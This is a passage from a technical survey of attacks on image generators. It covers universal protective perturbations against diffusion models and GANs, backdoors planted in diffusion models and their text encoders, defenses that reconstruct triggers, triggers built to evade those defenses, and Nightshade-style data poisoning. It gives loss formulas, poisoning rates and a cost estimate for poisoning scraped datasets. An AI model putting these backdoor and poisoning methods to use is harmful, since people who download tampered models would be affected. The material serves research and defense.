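All four GANs were used to compute the pattern, so these figures are little evidence of how it would affect a fifth. They do show that one pattern can work on very different faces and four separately designed networks. Hayes and Danezis (2017) had found something similar with classifiers in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, where they trained a network to produce universal patterns against three classifiers at once. Two of the classifiers made almost as many errors as they did under patterns aimed at them alone, but the third's error rate was 50 percent, compared with 67 percent under patterns aimed at it alone.

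### Injecting a concept into a diffusion model

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, computed one pattern for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pattern is meant to make the model treat any photograph as a picture of something else, such as a tiger.

They worked on the outputs of the cross-attention layers, where the denoiser combines the image with the prompt. Let $A_\ell(x,c)$ be the output of layer $\ell$ for image $x$ and prompt $c$. The first loss makes the protected photograph respond to the word "tiger" as a real picture of a tiger, $x_{\text{tar}}$, would:

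$$L_{\text{inj}}=\sum_\ell\|A_\ell(x+\delta,\,c_{\text{tar}})-A_\ell(x_{\text{tar}},\,c_{\text{tar}})\|^2$$

The second drives the response to the photograph's own description away from its normal value:

$$L_{\text{sup}}=-\sum_\ell\|A_\ell(x+\delta,\,c)-A_\ell(x,\,c)\|^2$$

Training minimizes the sum of the two over 10,000 image-caption pairs, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. Protecting a new photograph then only requires adding the trained perturbation to it.

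Lee and colleagues tested the pattern on 500 generated pictures of ten subjects, such as buses, cows and people. The competing per-image methods had a larger budget of 16/255. They included Semantic Attack, which disrupts the denoiser's attention maps. In the table, LPIPS measures how much the edits of protected and original pictures differ, so a higher value means more disruption. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between the original picture and its edit. Lower is better, and the value without protection was 0.744.

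| Protection | Pattern | Budget | LPIPS | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Universal | 10/255 | 0.606 | 0.673 |
| Lee and colleagues, no real training images | Universal | 10/255 | 0.557 | 0.685 |
| PhotoGuard's encoder loss | Universal | 10/255 | 0.452 | 0.708 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | Per image | 16/255 | 0.584 | 0.677 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | Per image | 16/255 | 0.552 | 0.662 |
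| Semantic Attack | Per image | 16/255 | 0.490 | 0.705 |

The universal pattern matched the per-image methods with a smaller budget. On real photographs it was level with PhotoGuard's encoder attack (LPIPS 0.609 against 0.605), but the comparison doesn't isolate universality because the methods also use different losses. When the encoder loss was used for both universal and per-image perturbations, the universal version was clearly weaker, partly because of its smaller budget. The editing setting was also fairly favorable to protection, because the edits began four fifths of the way to pure noise and retained only part of the source picture even without protection.

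The version without real training images used jigsaw-like synthetic pictures and only the first loss. It needed a single target image and lost fairly little effectiveness. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in a survey also called *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish "data-driven" methods from "data-independent" ones that use no images. Data-independent attacks on classifiers had often been much weaker. In the comparison by Hayes and Danezis, one such attack raised VGG-19's error rate on ImageNet from 29 to 41 percent, while the original algorithm raised it to 82 percent. The attack by Lee and colleagues probably lost so little effectiveness because the target image already supplies the features that the pattern has to imitate.

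The pattern transferred well from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to version 2.0 and InstructPix2Pix. Its LPIPS was 0.660 on version 2.0 and 0.527 on InstructPix2Pix, compared with 0.634 and 0.509 for PhotoGuard's encoder attack. These models have different denoisers but essentially the same image encoder, so we can't tell from these results how well the pattern would work on a model with a different encoder.

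A fixed pattern can also be recovered and removed. Anyone who can run a plain gray picture through the protection tool can extract the pattern and subtract it from other people's photographs. Averaging many protected pictures would also expose it. If a pixel varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 60 levels, the average of 400 pictures has a standard deviation of only 3, while the pattern shifts it by up to 10. Lee and colleagues reply that their method can produce many different patterns, even for the same target word. This makes recovery harder only if the tool keeps changing the pattern.

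### Training once and adapting to each image

Some methods do the heavy computation in advance but still adjust the perturbation to the image. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced FastProtect, which sorts the latent codes of its training images into four groups and trains a perturbation for each, plus a global one that it adds to every image. To choose the group perturbation for a new image, FastProtect runs the image through the encoder once and finds its group.

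The developers personalized Stable Diffusion 1.5 on protected pictures and measured the FID of the results, where higher means better protection. A single universal pattern scored 207.6, and PhotoGuard's per-image search scored 227.6. Four patterns averaged together scored 214.5, but choosing the right one for each image scored 225.9, which closes nine tenths of the gap between the single pattern and PhotoGuard. The formula above would predict this, because grouping similar codes reduces the variation within each group, which is the part of the distance a fixed pattern can't remove.

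FastProtect improved further by also attacking the encoder's intermediate layers (234.6) and by choosing a simple or busy target image to suit the photograph (238.8). Protection takes 0.04 seconds on a GPU and about 3 seconds on a CPU, while PhotoGuard takes 7 seconds on a GPU and about 6 minutes on a CPU.

In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained a small diffusion model to produce the perturbations. Their protective diffusion model turns random noise into a perturbation for a given photograph in 50 steps, which takes about a second. They first trained it to imitate perturbations from projected gradient descent, then to improve its own outputs under the same loss. In the second stage, they often compressed, resized or added noise to the protected image so that the model would learn to produce perturbations that survive such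 changes.

The loss is new too. Let $r=\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon$ be the denoiser's error on a protected image. When an imitator fine-tunes the model, the gradient of the training loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = 2\left(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} r,$$

so $r$ determines what the model learns from the image. Park and colleagues compute the average error $r_t$ for one target image and then look for perturbations that maximize $\langle r,r_t\rangle/\|r_t\|$, the extent of $r$ in that direction. The perturbations differ from photograph to photograph, but they all push the fine-tuned model toward the same mistake.

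A more obvious choice would be to minimize the distance between the two errors, which expands to

$$\|r-r_t\|^2=\|r\|^2-2\langle r,r_t\rangle+\|r_t\|^2 .$$

Its first term is the loss that the imitator is trying to reduce, so the attack would partly help the imitator. The experiments support this. Park and colleagues multiplied the generated faces' similarity to the real person by the share of pictures in which a detector found a face. This score was 0.406 without protection, 0.360 when they minimized the distance, and 0.346 when they made the error as large as possible in no particular direction. Their own loss, which makes the error consistent, reduced the score to 0.069.

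On 20 people, with a budget of 12/255, the protective model reduced the score from 0.443 to 0.061, while PhotoGuard reduced it to 0.151. The protective model's perturbations were somewhat easier to see than PhotoGuard's, but a weakened version with less visible perturbations than PhotoGuard's still reduced the score to 0.084.

Park and colleagues also computed a universal pattern with the same loss. The generated faces' similarity to the real person was 0.222 with that pattern and 0.118 with the protective model. The gap was wider for artworks, where similarity to the artist's style was 0.414 without protection, 0.356 with the universal pattern and 0.145 with the protective model.

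This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, whose universal pattern performed about as well as per-image methods, but they compared a new universal loss with older per-image ones. Park and colleagues and FastProtect's developers kept the loss more nearly constant in their comparisons, and both found that a single pattern protects somewhat less well. The tasks also differ. An edit uses one photograph once, while personalization trains on several and changes the model's weights during training.

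### A diffusion model and a GAN together

The owner of a photograph may not know whether someone will edit it with a diffusion model or a GAN. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, looked for perturbations that work against both. Their method, ATFS, runs a new search for every photograph, so "universal" in the title refers to models rather than images.

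They argue that simply adding the two attacks' losses fails because their pixel gradients are nearly orthogonal,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle\nabla_x L_{\text{diffusion}},\,\nabla_x L_{\text{GAN}}\rangle\approx 0,$$

and that the gradients therefore interfere destructively. ATFS gives both models the same goal instead. It takes one image with a strong pattern, such as stripes, and pulls the protected photograph toward it in the features of each model's encoder:

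$$\min_\delta\;\sum_k w_k\,\|\Phi_k(x+\delta)-\Phi_k(x_{\text{target}})\|^2$$

For Stable Diffusion, $\Phi_k$ is the output of the image encoder, and for the GAN it is a deep layer of the generator's encoder. The program scales the gradients to the same length before adding them, so that neither model dominates the sum.

The table shows the structural similarity between edits of protected faces and the normal edits, where 1 means identical and lower numbers mean better protection. ATFS used a budget of 6/255. Anti-Forgery is a protection designed for GANs. PCGrad removes the conflicting parts of gradients before adding them.

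| Protection | SDEdit with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | StarGAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.999 |
| Mist | 0.639 | 0.801 |
| Anti-Forgery | 0.753 | 0.546 |
| Both losses added | 0.681 | 0.650 |
| Both losses with PCGrad | 0.656 | 0.620 |
| ATFS | 0.512 | 0.523 |

ATFS did best against both editors, and at 2/255 it still scored 0.646 and 0.592. The explanation is weaker than the result. Zhang and colleagues state the orthogonality as an observation but report no measured angles. Orthogonal gradients also do not cancel, because cancellation requires gradients that point in opposite directions. If two gradients of equal length are orthogonal, their sum makes an angle of 45 degrees with each, and a step along it raises each loss by about 71 percent as much as a step of the same length along that loss's own gradient. In an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, almost any two unrelated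 gradients are nearly orthogonal.

The table fits this arithmetic better than it fits cancellation. Adding the losses lowered similarity 80 percent as much as Mist did on SDEdit and 77 percent as much as Anti-Forgery did on StarGAN. CMUA-Watermark also suggests that joint attacks often fail because of how the perturbations are optimized and combined, since choosing better step sizes and blending the perturbations was enough to make one pattern work on all four GANs.

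A common target can still help, even if the two encoders represent faces differently. If an encoder were linear, with matrix $J_k$, the downhill direction of its loss at the original photograph would be $2J_k^\top J_k(x_{\text{target}}-x)$. Whatever $J_k$ is, this direction has a positive component toward the target image, so both encoders favor changes that blend in some of the target's stripes. But ATFS also beat Mist on Stable Diffusion alone, where no second model interferes, so part of its advantage probably comes from a better loss or target image. Measuring the angle between the two encoders' gradients, with and without a common target, would show how much alignment contributes.

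Zhang and colleagues' figures show that a protection made for one architecture can have some effect on a different one, although they also say that it "fails completely against another". Mist lowered StarGAN's similarity from 0.999 to 0.801, about two fifths of the drop that ATFS achieved. Mist's drop corresponds to a typical difference of 15 levels out of 255 per pixel value. StarGAN must have amplified the perturbation if the budget was 6/255, but it could have just copied the pattern into its output if the budget was Mist's usual 17/255.

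BlurGuard is better evidence for the claim, because its perturbations hardly changed the faces swapped by the GAN SimSwap. On this evidence, transfer between architectures is weak, and how weak depends on the pair of models. The per-pixel budget may also matter. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed budget and shapes the perturbation inside a diffusion model's denoising process. It reports strong transfer across GAN and diffusion face generators.

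### Encoders, attention or generation itself

The methods differ in which kind of generality they achieve.

| Method | Same pattern for every image? | Models attacked in the main computation |
|---|---|---|
| CMUA-Watermark | Yes | Four GANs |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| FastProtect | No, it selects from a small set | Stable Diffusion's encoder |
| Protective diffusion model | No, but it needs no new search | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
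| ATFS | No | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a GAN |

Attention is a useful target for attacks, but it is unlikely to be the common reason they work. Among the universal patterns that Lee and colleagues compared, the one aimed at cross-attention outputs did much better than the one aimed at the encoder. However, both patterns reach the denoiser through the encoder, as in the earlier experiments on Stable Diffusion's modules. The encoder attacks in FastProtect and ATFS also don't target cross-attention.

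Generative modeling itself is an even weaker explanation, because classifiers have universal perturbations too. Classifiers, face-editing GANs and latent diffusion models all have a learned network that turns pixels into features and amplifies certain patterns in almost any picture. This suggests that the encoder is the vulnerable part of a latent diffusion model, which fits the evidence that pixel-space models resist the same attacks.

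Different encoders don't necessarily amplify the same patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that Mist barely affected VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that stores images as a sequence of discrete codes, where the similarity stayed at 0.92. In a larger test, Park and colleagues protected faces with perturbations made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then personalized other models on those faces. On version 2.1, which has the same image encoder, their method reduced the face score by 83 percent, the same as on 1.5. On SDXL, which has a different autoencoder, it reduced the score by only 30 percent, and PhotoGuard and the four other methods they tested gave no protection. SDXL also has a new denoiser and new text encoders, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole loss of protection. A universal pattern computed against a pixel-space diffusion model would be a cleaner test, because any success would have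 to come from the denoiser.

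## Backdoors planted during training

Someone who trains or fine-tunes a generator can plant a backdoor in it and publish it, but the attack works only if people use the model. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, describe a user who downloads such a model, measures the FID of its images and keeps it if the score is as good as advertised. The model must therefore produce good ordinary images and also respond reliably to the trigger. Researchers planted the backdoors themselves in the experiments below, so the results show what someone who controls the training can do, but not how many models on public platforms contain a backdoor.

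### Changing the path from noise to image

GANs are fairly simple to backdoor because they generate an image in one pass. An attacker can add a term to the training loss that pulls the output toward a target image $y$ whenever the input vector contains the trigger:

$$\|G(z_{\text{trigger}})-y\|^2$$

In *TrojDiff*, Chen, Song and Li (2023) describe BAAAN, an attack of this type on GANs and autoencoders. They point out that it doesn't carry over directly to diffusion models, because the noise-prediction loss doesn't involve the finished image. The attacker has to change what the denoiser learns at each denoising step.

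BadDiffusion, the method that Chou and colleagues introduced, does this with a second noising process. Let $g$ be the trigger, such as a gray box, and let $r$ be a training image with the trigger pasted onto it. Clean examples still follow the usual process, $x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$, while poisoned ones follow

$$x'_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,y+(1-\sqrt{a_t})\,r+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $a_t$ falls toward zero, the clean process ends in pure noise, while the backdoored one ends in noise centered on $r$. A denoiser that can reverse both turns pure noise into an ordinary image and noise containing the trigger into $y$.

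The attacker wants this to work with the ordinary sampler, which only knows how to remove noise. But each backdoored step also moves the image toward $r$, by $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta_t})\,r$, so the denoiser has to include this shift in its noise prediction. The sampler multiplies that prediction by $\beta_t/\sqrt{1-a_t}$ before subtracting it. The combined loss is therefore

$$L=\begin{cases}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 & \text{for clean examples}\\[4pt] \|\epsilon+k_t\,r-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\|^2 & \text{for poisoned examples}\end{cases}\qquad k_t=\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-\beta_t})\sqrt{1-a_t}}{\beta_t}$$

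Because $\beta_t$ is small, $k_t$ is close to $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-a_t}$. At the noisiest steps, the denoiser learns to predict the noise plus about half of $r$. To activate the backdoor, someone adds $g$ to the starting noise and runs the sampler as usual.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that use the second line of the loss. An attacker who can only add pictures to someone else's training data can't plant this backdoor, because nobody else would train with that line.

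### Poisoning rates and a simple defense

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs (passes through the data). In the table, the trigger is a gray box and the target is a picture of a hat. Similarity to the hat is measured as structural similarity. The last column shows the effect of clipping, a defense.

| Poisoning rate | FID of ordinary images | Similarity to the hat | Similarity with clipping |
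|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.8 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 8.9 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 10.3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, which Chou and colleagues consider enough in most cases, similarity to the target image was only 0.27 to 0.65 across the ten combinations of trigger and target they tried. At 10 percent, it was above 0.9 in all ten. On CelebA-HQ faces, with eyeglasses as the trigger and a cat as the target, the backdoor worked at a poisoning rate of 20 percent, and the FID of ordinary faces fell from 8.4 to 7.4.

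The backdoor itself is unlikely to have improved the ordinary images. The fairer baseline is a model fine-tuned for 50 epochs on clean images only. Chou and colleagues report an FID of about 28.6 for that model and call it better than the original model's 14.8. Lower FID is better, so the 28.6 may be a misprint.

Clipping works during generation. At each step, the sampler estimates the finished image from the current noisy one, and the defender cuts off any pixel value outside the valid range of −1 to 1. Chou and colleagues found this by accident and suspected that it weakens the trigger's influence. The formulas above support them. For a backdoored input, the estimate works out to about

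$$y+\frac{(1-\sqrt{a_t})^2}{2\sqrt{a_t}}\,r.$$

At the first denoising step, where $\sqrt{a_t}$ is about 0.006, the estimate contains $r$ multiplied by about 80. Clipping removes nearly all of this term, so the sampler no longer reaches the target. The FID of ordinary images hardly changed.

They also tried adversarial neuron pruning, a method from image classification that perturbs the model's weights in the hope that a backdoored model will reveal its target. It was unstable, and raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 made it fail.

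A more basic obstacle for the attacker is that the trigger has to be in the starting noise, which the sampler normally draws at random, so a user who runs the model themselves is very unlikely to produce it by chance. The risk is greater when the model starts from a picture that someone else supplied. When Chou and colleagues used a backdoored model to repair damaged images, it repaired those without the trigger and turned those with it into the target image.

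### More targets and faster samplers

TrojDiff uses a different backdoored process, in which the noise becomes weaker as well as shifted:

$$x'_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,y+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\big(\gamma\epsilon+(1-\gamma)g\big)$$

Chen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 when blending a picture of Hello Kitty into the noise. The denoiser still learns to predict plain $\epsilon$, so the sampler has to subtract the trigger at each step. This simplifies training, but anyone activating the backdoor must run a modified sampler.

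The target $y$ can now be a whole class of images instead of one fixed image. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues made the trigger produce varied pictures of horses or handwritten eights (which don't occur in CIFAR-10), or a single picture of Mickey Mouse. With the Hello Kitty trigger, a classifier classified 90.1 percent of the horse pictures as horses, about the same as for real horse photographs, and 99.3 percent of the eights as eights. The Mickey Mouse pictures were nearly exact copies. The FID of ordinary images was between 4.6 and 4.8 in all three cases, compared with 4.6 after fine-tuning on clean data.

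Each TrojDiff training step combines ordinary examples with backdoored ones, so the attack has no poisoning rate in the usual sense. When the target is horses, the backdoored examples are the horses already in the batch, about a tenth of it. The trigger had produced no horses after 20,000 steps, but by 50,000 steps the success rate was 86 percent.

Chen and colleagues also tried a small white square as the trigger. When the square was pure white, the generated eights often had a gray patch in the corner, because a fixed block of pixels gives the model no randomness to turn into different digits. Keeping a tenth of the noise inside the square solved the problem.

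The BadDiffusion backdoor can fail when users replace the original sampler with a faster one, as many do. With a stop sign as both trigger and target and a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the mean squared error between output and target was 0.009 under the original sampler. Under DDIM, a popular fast sampler, it was 0.128, close to the 0.148 of a model with no backdoor.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, traced this to randomness. The original sampler adds fresh noise at every step, while many fast ones add none and need a correction twice as large. With the usual noise schedule, the denoiser should predict approximately

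$$\epsilon+\frac{\sqrt{1-a_t}}{1+\zeta}\,r,$$

where $\zeta$ is 1 for a sampler that adds noise and 0 for one that doesn't. BadDiffusion is the case $\zeta=1$. The attacker has to choose $\zeta$ during training, so it helps to know which type of sampler people will use.

With this correction, a poisoning rate of about 10 percent was enough on CIFAR-10 for all the samplers tested. The FID of ordinary images stayed below that of the original model at rates up to 70 percent. On CelebA-HQ, a rate of 20 percent worked but raised the FID by 25 to 85 percent. VillanDiffusion also allows other noise schedules and works on latent diffusion models.

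Clipping was much less useful here. With most of the fast samplers, the backdoor survived and ordinary images got worse. This may be partly because, with $\zeta=0$, the estimate of the finished image becomes $y-(1-\sqrt{a_t})\,r$. This estimate never goes far outside the valid range, so clipping has little to remove.

### Triggers in the prompt

Text triggers are a more realistic threat because people type prompts or copy them from elsewhere. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by changing only its CLIP text encoder. One trigger was the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin "o" but has a different character code. They suggest that a malicious tool for improving prompts could insert the letter without the user noticing.

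The attacker makes a copy $\tilde E$ of the original encoder $E$ and trains the copy with

$$L=\mathbb{E}_w\,d\big(\tilde E(w),E(w)\big)+0.1\;\mathbb{E}_v\,d\big(\tilde E(v\oplus s),E(p)\big).$$

Here $w$ is an ordinary prompt, $v\oplus s$ is a prompt containing the trigger, $p$ is the prompt the attacker wants the model to follow, and $d$ measures how different two encodings are. The first term preserves the encoder's normal behavior, and the second trains the encoder to give the denoiser the encoding of $p$ for any prompt containing the trigger. In a variant, the trigger only adds an attribute, such as making the picture black and white. The attacker needs a collection of English text but no images.

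In the standard setting, each batch had 128 ordinary prompts and 32 with the trigger, a poisoning rate of 20 percent for a single backdoor. Planting one took less than two minutes. Struppek and colleagues measured success by how closely the pictures matched $p$, and the match remained good with 32 backdoors in one encoder. The FID for ordinary prompts was 17.05 with the original encoder and not noticeably higher with a backdoored one. The attack sometimes left parts of the user's request in the picture, and some prompts needed more than one changed letter.

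A filter for non-Latin characters would catch the Cyrillic trigger, but Struppek and colleagues also used emojis and ordinary words. Replacing the encoder with a fresh copy of the public original is more reliable, since the attack changes nothing else. This backdoor is in a shared component, whereas BadDiffusion and TrojDiff plant theirs in the denoiser.

An attacker can also edit the denoiser's weights directly. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of these attacks, lists EvilEdit as one that adapts a technique for editing what a diffusion model knows. Edits of this type usually change the matrices that bring the prompt into the cross-attention layers. Let $W_0$ be such a matrix, $c_s$ the vector for the trigger and $c_p$ the vector for the target concept. The attacker looks for a new matrix $W$ that treats the trigger like the target but stays close to the original:

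$$\min_W\;\|Wc_s-W_0c_p\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2$$

This has an exact solution:

$$W=W_0+\frac{W_0(c_p-c_s)\,c_s^\top}{\lambda+\|c_s\|^2}$$

For any other word with vector $c$, the output changes in proportion to $c_s^\top c$. The edit therefore hardly affects clean prompts if the trigger's vector is nearly orthogonal to those of ordinary words. An edit like this needs no training images, so the poisoning rate doesn't apply.

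### Backdoors in adapters

Many users download small add-ons, called adapters, instead of a complete model. Adapters are often made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues used LoRA to backdoor Stable Diffusion 1.4 without changing its text encoder. They trained with the ordinary noise-prediction loss, pairing normal captions with their original images and captions that contained a trigger word with the target image. They weighted the losses for the two kinds of pairs equally.

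The attack's success depended on how much the trigger changed the caption's encoding. If the encoding barely changes, the denoiser receives nearly the same input for captions with and without the trigger, so it also produces the target for ordinary captions. The made-up word "mignneko" worked on a set of captioned faces and a set of 833 Pokémon pictures, while "anonymous" worked on the faces but poorly on the Pokémon. The backdoored face model had a slightly better FID for clean captions than the model without a backdoor, but the backdoored Pokémon model did not. According to *BackdoorDM*, an attacker can also plant a backdoor through personalization by teaching the model to associate the new word with the wrong subject.

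A poisoned model can also do harm without a trigger that the attacker controls. The faint logos described earlier, which made Gemini add a particular brand of car, had to be drawn into each picture by hand or by a program. In the same work, Sun and colleagues used LoRA to train a text-to-image model to add such logos itself, a method they call CuePoison. Training began with clearly visible logos that differed from the background by 32 levels out of 255, and gradually reduced the difference to 2. Extra terms in the loss gave more weight to the logo's pixels and penalized changes around it.

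On average, the logo got into the generated picture 84 percent of the time. The full attack, in which GPT or Gemini then made the logo visible during a related edit, succeeded 48 percent of the time. A user who noticed the logo would probably blame the editor, even though nobody had tampered with it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Wei and colleagues divide methods of removing backdoors into general repairs, such as further fine-tuning, and methods that first recover the trigger. A method called Elijah takes the second approach, using the regularity that BadDiffusion's loss creates. At the last noising step $T$, the denoiser responds to the trigger by adding about half of it to its noise prediction. In simplified form, Elijah looks for a nonzero pattern $\tau$ with that property:

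$$\min_\tau\;\Big\|\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T)\big]-\tfrac12\tau\Big\|$$

If the defence Elijah finds a trigger pattern, it can identify the model as backdoored and then train the model to ignore the pattern. Elijah detected the BadDiffusion attack at every poisoning rate from 5 to 90 percent, reduced the attack's success to zero and changed the FID of ordinary images by at most 0.2. These figures come from a comparison in *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a trigger designed to evade such methods.

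The trigger in this attack is a universal adversarial perturbation. A small network trained against an ordinary image classifier generates it, with no access to the diffusion model. The attacker adds the pattern faintly across the whole training image instead of pasting a box onto it, then plants the backdoor using VillanDiffusion's loss.

On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for VillanDiffusion with a visible trigger. The backdoored model's ordinary images had an FID of about 19, slightly better than the untampered model's 20. Some of the success rates may come from very few images, since an older type of universal perturbation scored 43.75 percent, exactly 7 out of 16. But the new trigger also scored higher on similarity to the target, 0.98 to 0.69, and that was measured on 10,000 images.

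Elijah failed to detect this backdoor at every poisoning rate, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100 percent. Trying to repair the model with an incorrectly reconstructed trigger raised the FID of ordinary images by as much as 15. TERD, a later method, reconstructs the trigger more carefully and then checks the starting noise for it. It flagged all the noise samples containing gray boxes or stop signs, but none of those containing the new trigger.

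Han and colleagues suggest that small, unstructured noise is hard for these searches to find. This is plausible, because a gray box is one simple shape, while their trigger has 3,072 values with no obvious pattern. But a better search might still reconstruct the trigger.

They also call the trigger universal, although it worked much less well on NCSN, an early score-based model. There, a poisoning rate of 50 percent gave a success rate of only 12 percent. A poisoning rate of 98 percent gave a success rate of 82 percent but raised the FID from 24 to 73.

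I also doubt that the trigger is as faint in the starting noise as it is in the training images. Han and colleagues measured its Euclidean length on CIFAR-10 images as 1.80. Starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so a trigger of that length shifts it by only 1.8 standard deviations. Any model that responded to 99 percent of the shifted samples would also respond to at least 70 percent of the clean ones. If the length was measured on pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, the shift would be twice as large, but the minimum would still be about 10 percent. Ordinary generation would then produce many hats, which the FID rules out.

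Han and colleagues also mention that an untampered model turns noise containing the trigger into black images. Such a small shift shouldn't do that, so the trigger they added to the noise was probably much stronger than the one they measured. If so, a simple statistical check of the starting noise might detect it without reconstructing anything.

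## Poisoned images and captions in scraped data

An attacker who can't change the training code or the finished weights can still publish images and hope that a developer collects them. This attacker has much less control than someone who trains a backdoored model, because they don't choose the loss or the number of training steps and often don't know which model will train on the images.

An attacker can get images into a scraped dataset fairly easily. Collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve new images from the old addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M this way, or 40,000 images, at about $60. The buyer can't change the captions, because they are stored in the list itself.

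*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) simulated such an attack using domains on sale for a total of $1,000, replacing the images only in a local copy of the dataset. Poisoning 1,000 images, 0.00025 percent of the total, made a newly trained CLIP model misclassify the targeted picture 60 percent of the time.

CLIP is not an image generator. In all the generator experiments below, researchers trained the poisoned models themselves, usually by fine-tuning a public model on a small dataset. None of these works documents poisoned images changing a production generator.

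### Few examples of any one concept

Older poisoning attacks often needed to corrupt up to a fifth of the training data, which seems impossible with hundreds of millions of images. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker who wants to spoil only one concept competes with only the images of that concept. They counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, which has about 600 million images. More than 92 percent of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04 percent of the images, or 240,000. When they also counted images related to the noun in meaning, the 0.04 percent limit rose to 0.2 percent.

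Suppose 6,000 of the 600 million images show one breed of dog. A hundred poisoned images are then 0.00002 percent of the dataset but 1.6 percent of the pictures the model learns that breed from. If a developer later trains the model further on a random sample of 100,000 images, the sample will contain about one clean picture of the breed, and a hundred poisoned images in that sample would far outnumber it.

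The argument depends on captions, which divide the data into concepts. It doesn't apply to a GAN that turns random vectors into faces, because that GAN has no prompts to attack and its training images all show the same concept.

### Nightshade

The simplest poison is a picture of a cat with the caption "dog", but a person or a program that checks captions can spot it. Nightshade leaves the caption correct. It starts with a real picture $x$ of a dog and an "anchor" picture $x_a$ of a cat, made by an existing image generator. It then looks for a small perturbation that moves the dog toward the cat in the features $F$ that the model uses:

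$$\min_\delta\;\|F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\|\quad\text{with}\quad \text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)\le p$$

This calculation is nearly the same as the one in Glaze, which many of the same researchers developed, but the target is a different subject instead of a different style. People still see a dog, so the caption looks right, but a latent diffusion model trains on something closer to the code of a cat and learns to produce cat-like codes for the word "dog".

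The poisoned images work well together because they all push the model toward the same wrong answer. If 100 images each change the weights by one unit in the same direction, the total change is 100 units, compared with about 10 if the directions are random. Park and colleagues also found that consistent errors were more effective when they protected photographs against personalization.

Shan and colleagues trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned images. They also continued training three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, on a mix of clean and poisoned images. They put the number of clean images for this stage at 100,000 in the main text and 50,000 in the appendix. For SDXL, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to control the output for a prompt. That is impressively few compared with the hundreds of millions of images in the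 original training data, but much less so compared with the clean images in the continued training. If those clean images were a random sample of 100,000, most nouns would have appeared in fewer than 40 of their captions.

The attack's success on DeepFloyd IF is surprising because pixel-space models resisted most perturbations in the editing experiments. The results are compatible, however, because poisoning changes the model's weights as it trains on the altered images, and Nightshade limits the perceptual difference instead of the change to each pixel. The attack's success suggests that poisoning can work without a fragile image encoder.

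The damage also spread to related words. The table shows how often a classifier failed to find the requested concept in the generated picture, depending on how far that concept's text encoding was from the poisoned concept's.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
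| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" also affects "puppy" and "wolf", so a developer can't fix the problem by blocking one word. But the spread is a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) used poisoning to make harmless prompts produce unsafe pictures, and found that the effect spread to prompts the attack did not target. It identifies similarity between concepts as an important cause.

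When Shan and colleagues poisoned many unrelated concepts at once, the model got worse at everything. Its CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.24 with 250 poisoned concepts and to 0.21 with 500, compared with 0.20 for random noise. But at 100 images per concept, poisoning 250 concepts takes 25,000 images, which would be at least a fifth of the training data in this experiment. Artists acting together would need far more images to make up a similar share of a full pretraining set.

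*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) traces this collapse to cross-attention, and models it as aligning a graph of related words with a graph of related visual features. Each poisoned concept adds image-caption pairs that contradict the rest, which makes the alignment harder. With enough of these pairs, the model maps even clean prompts to meaningless features and produces incoherent pictures.

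### Spreading a protected picture over many examples

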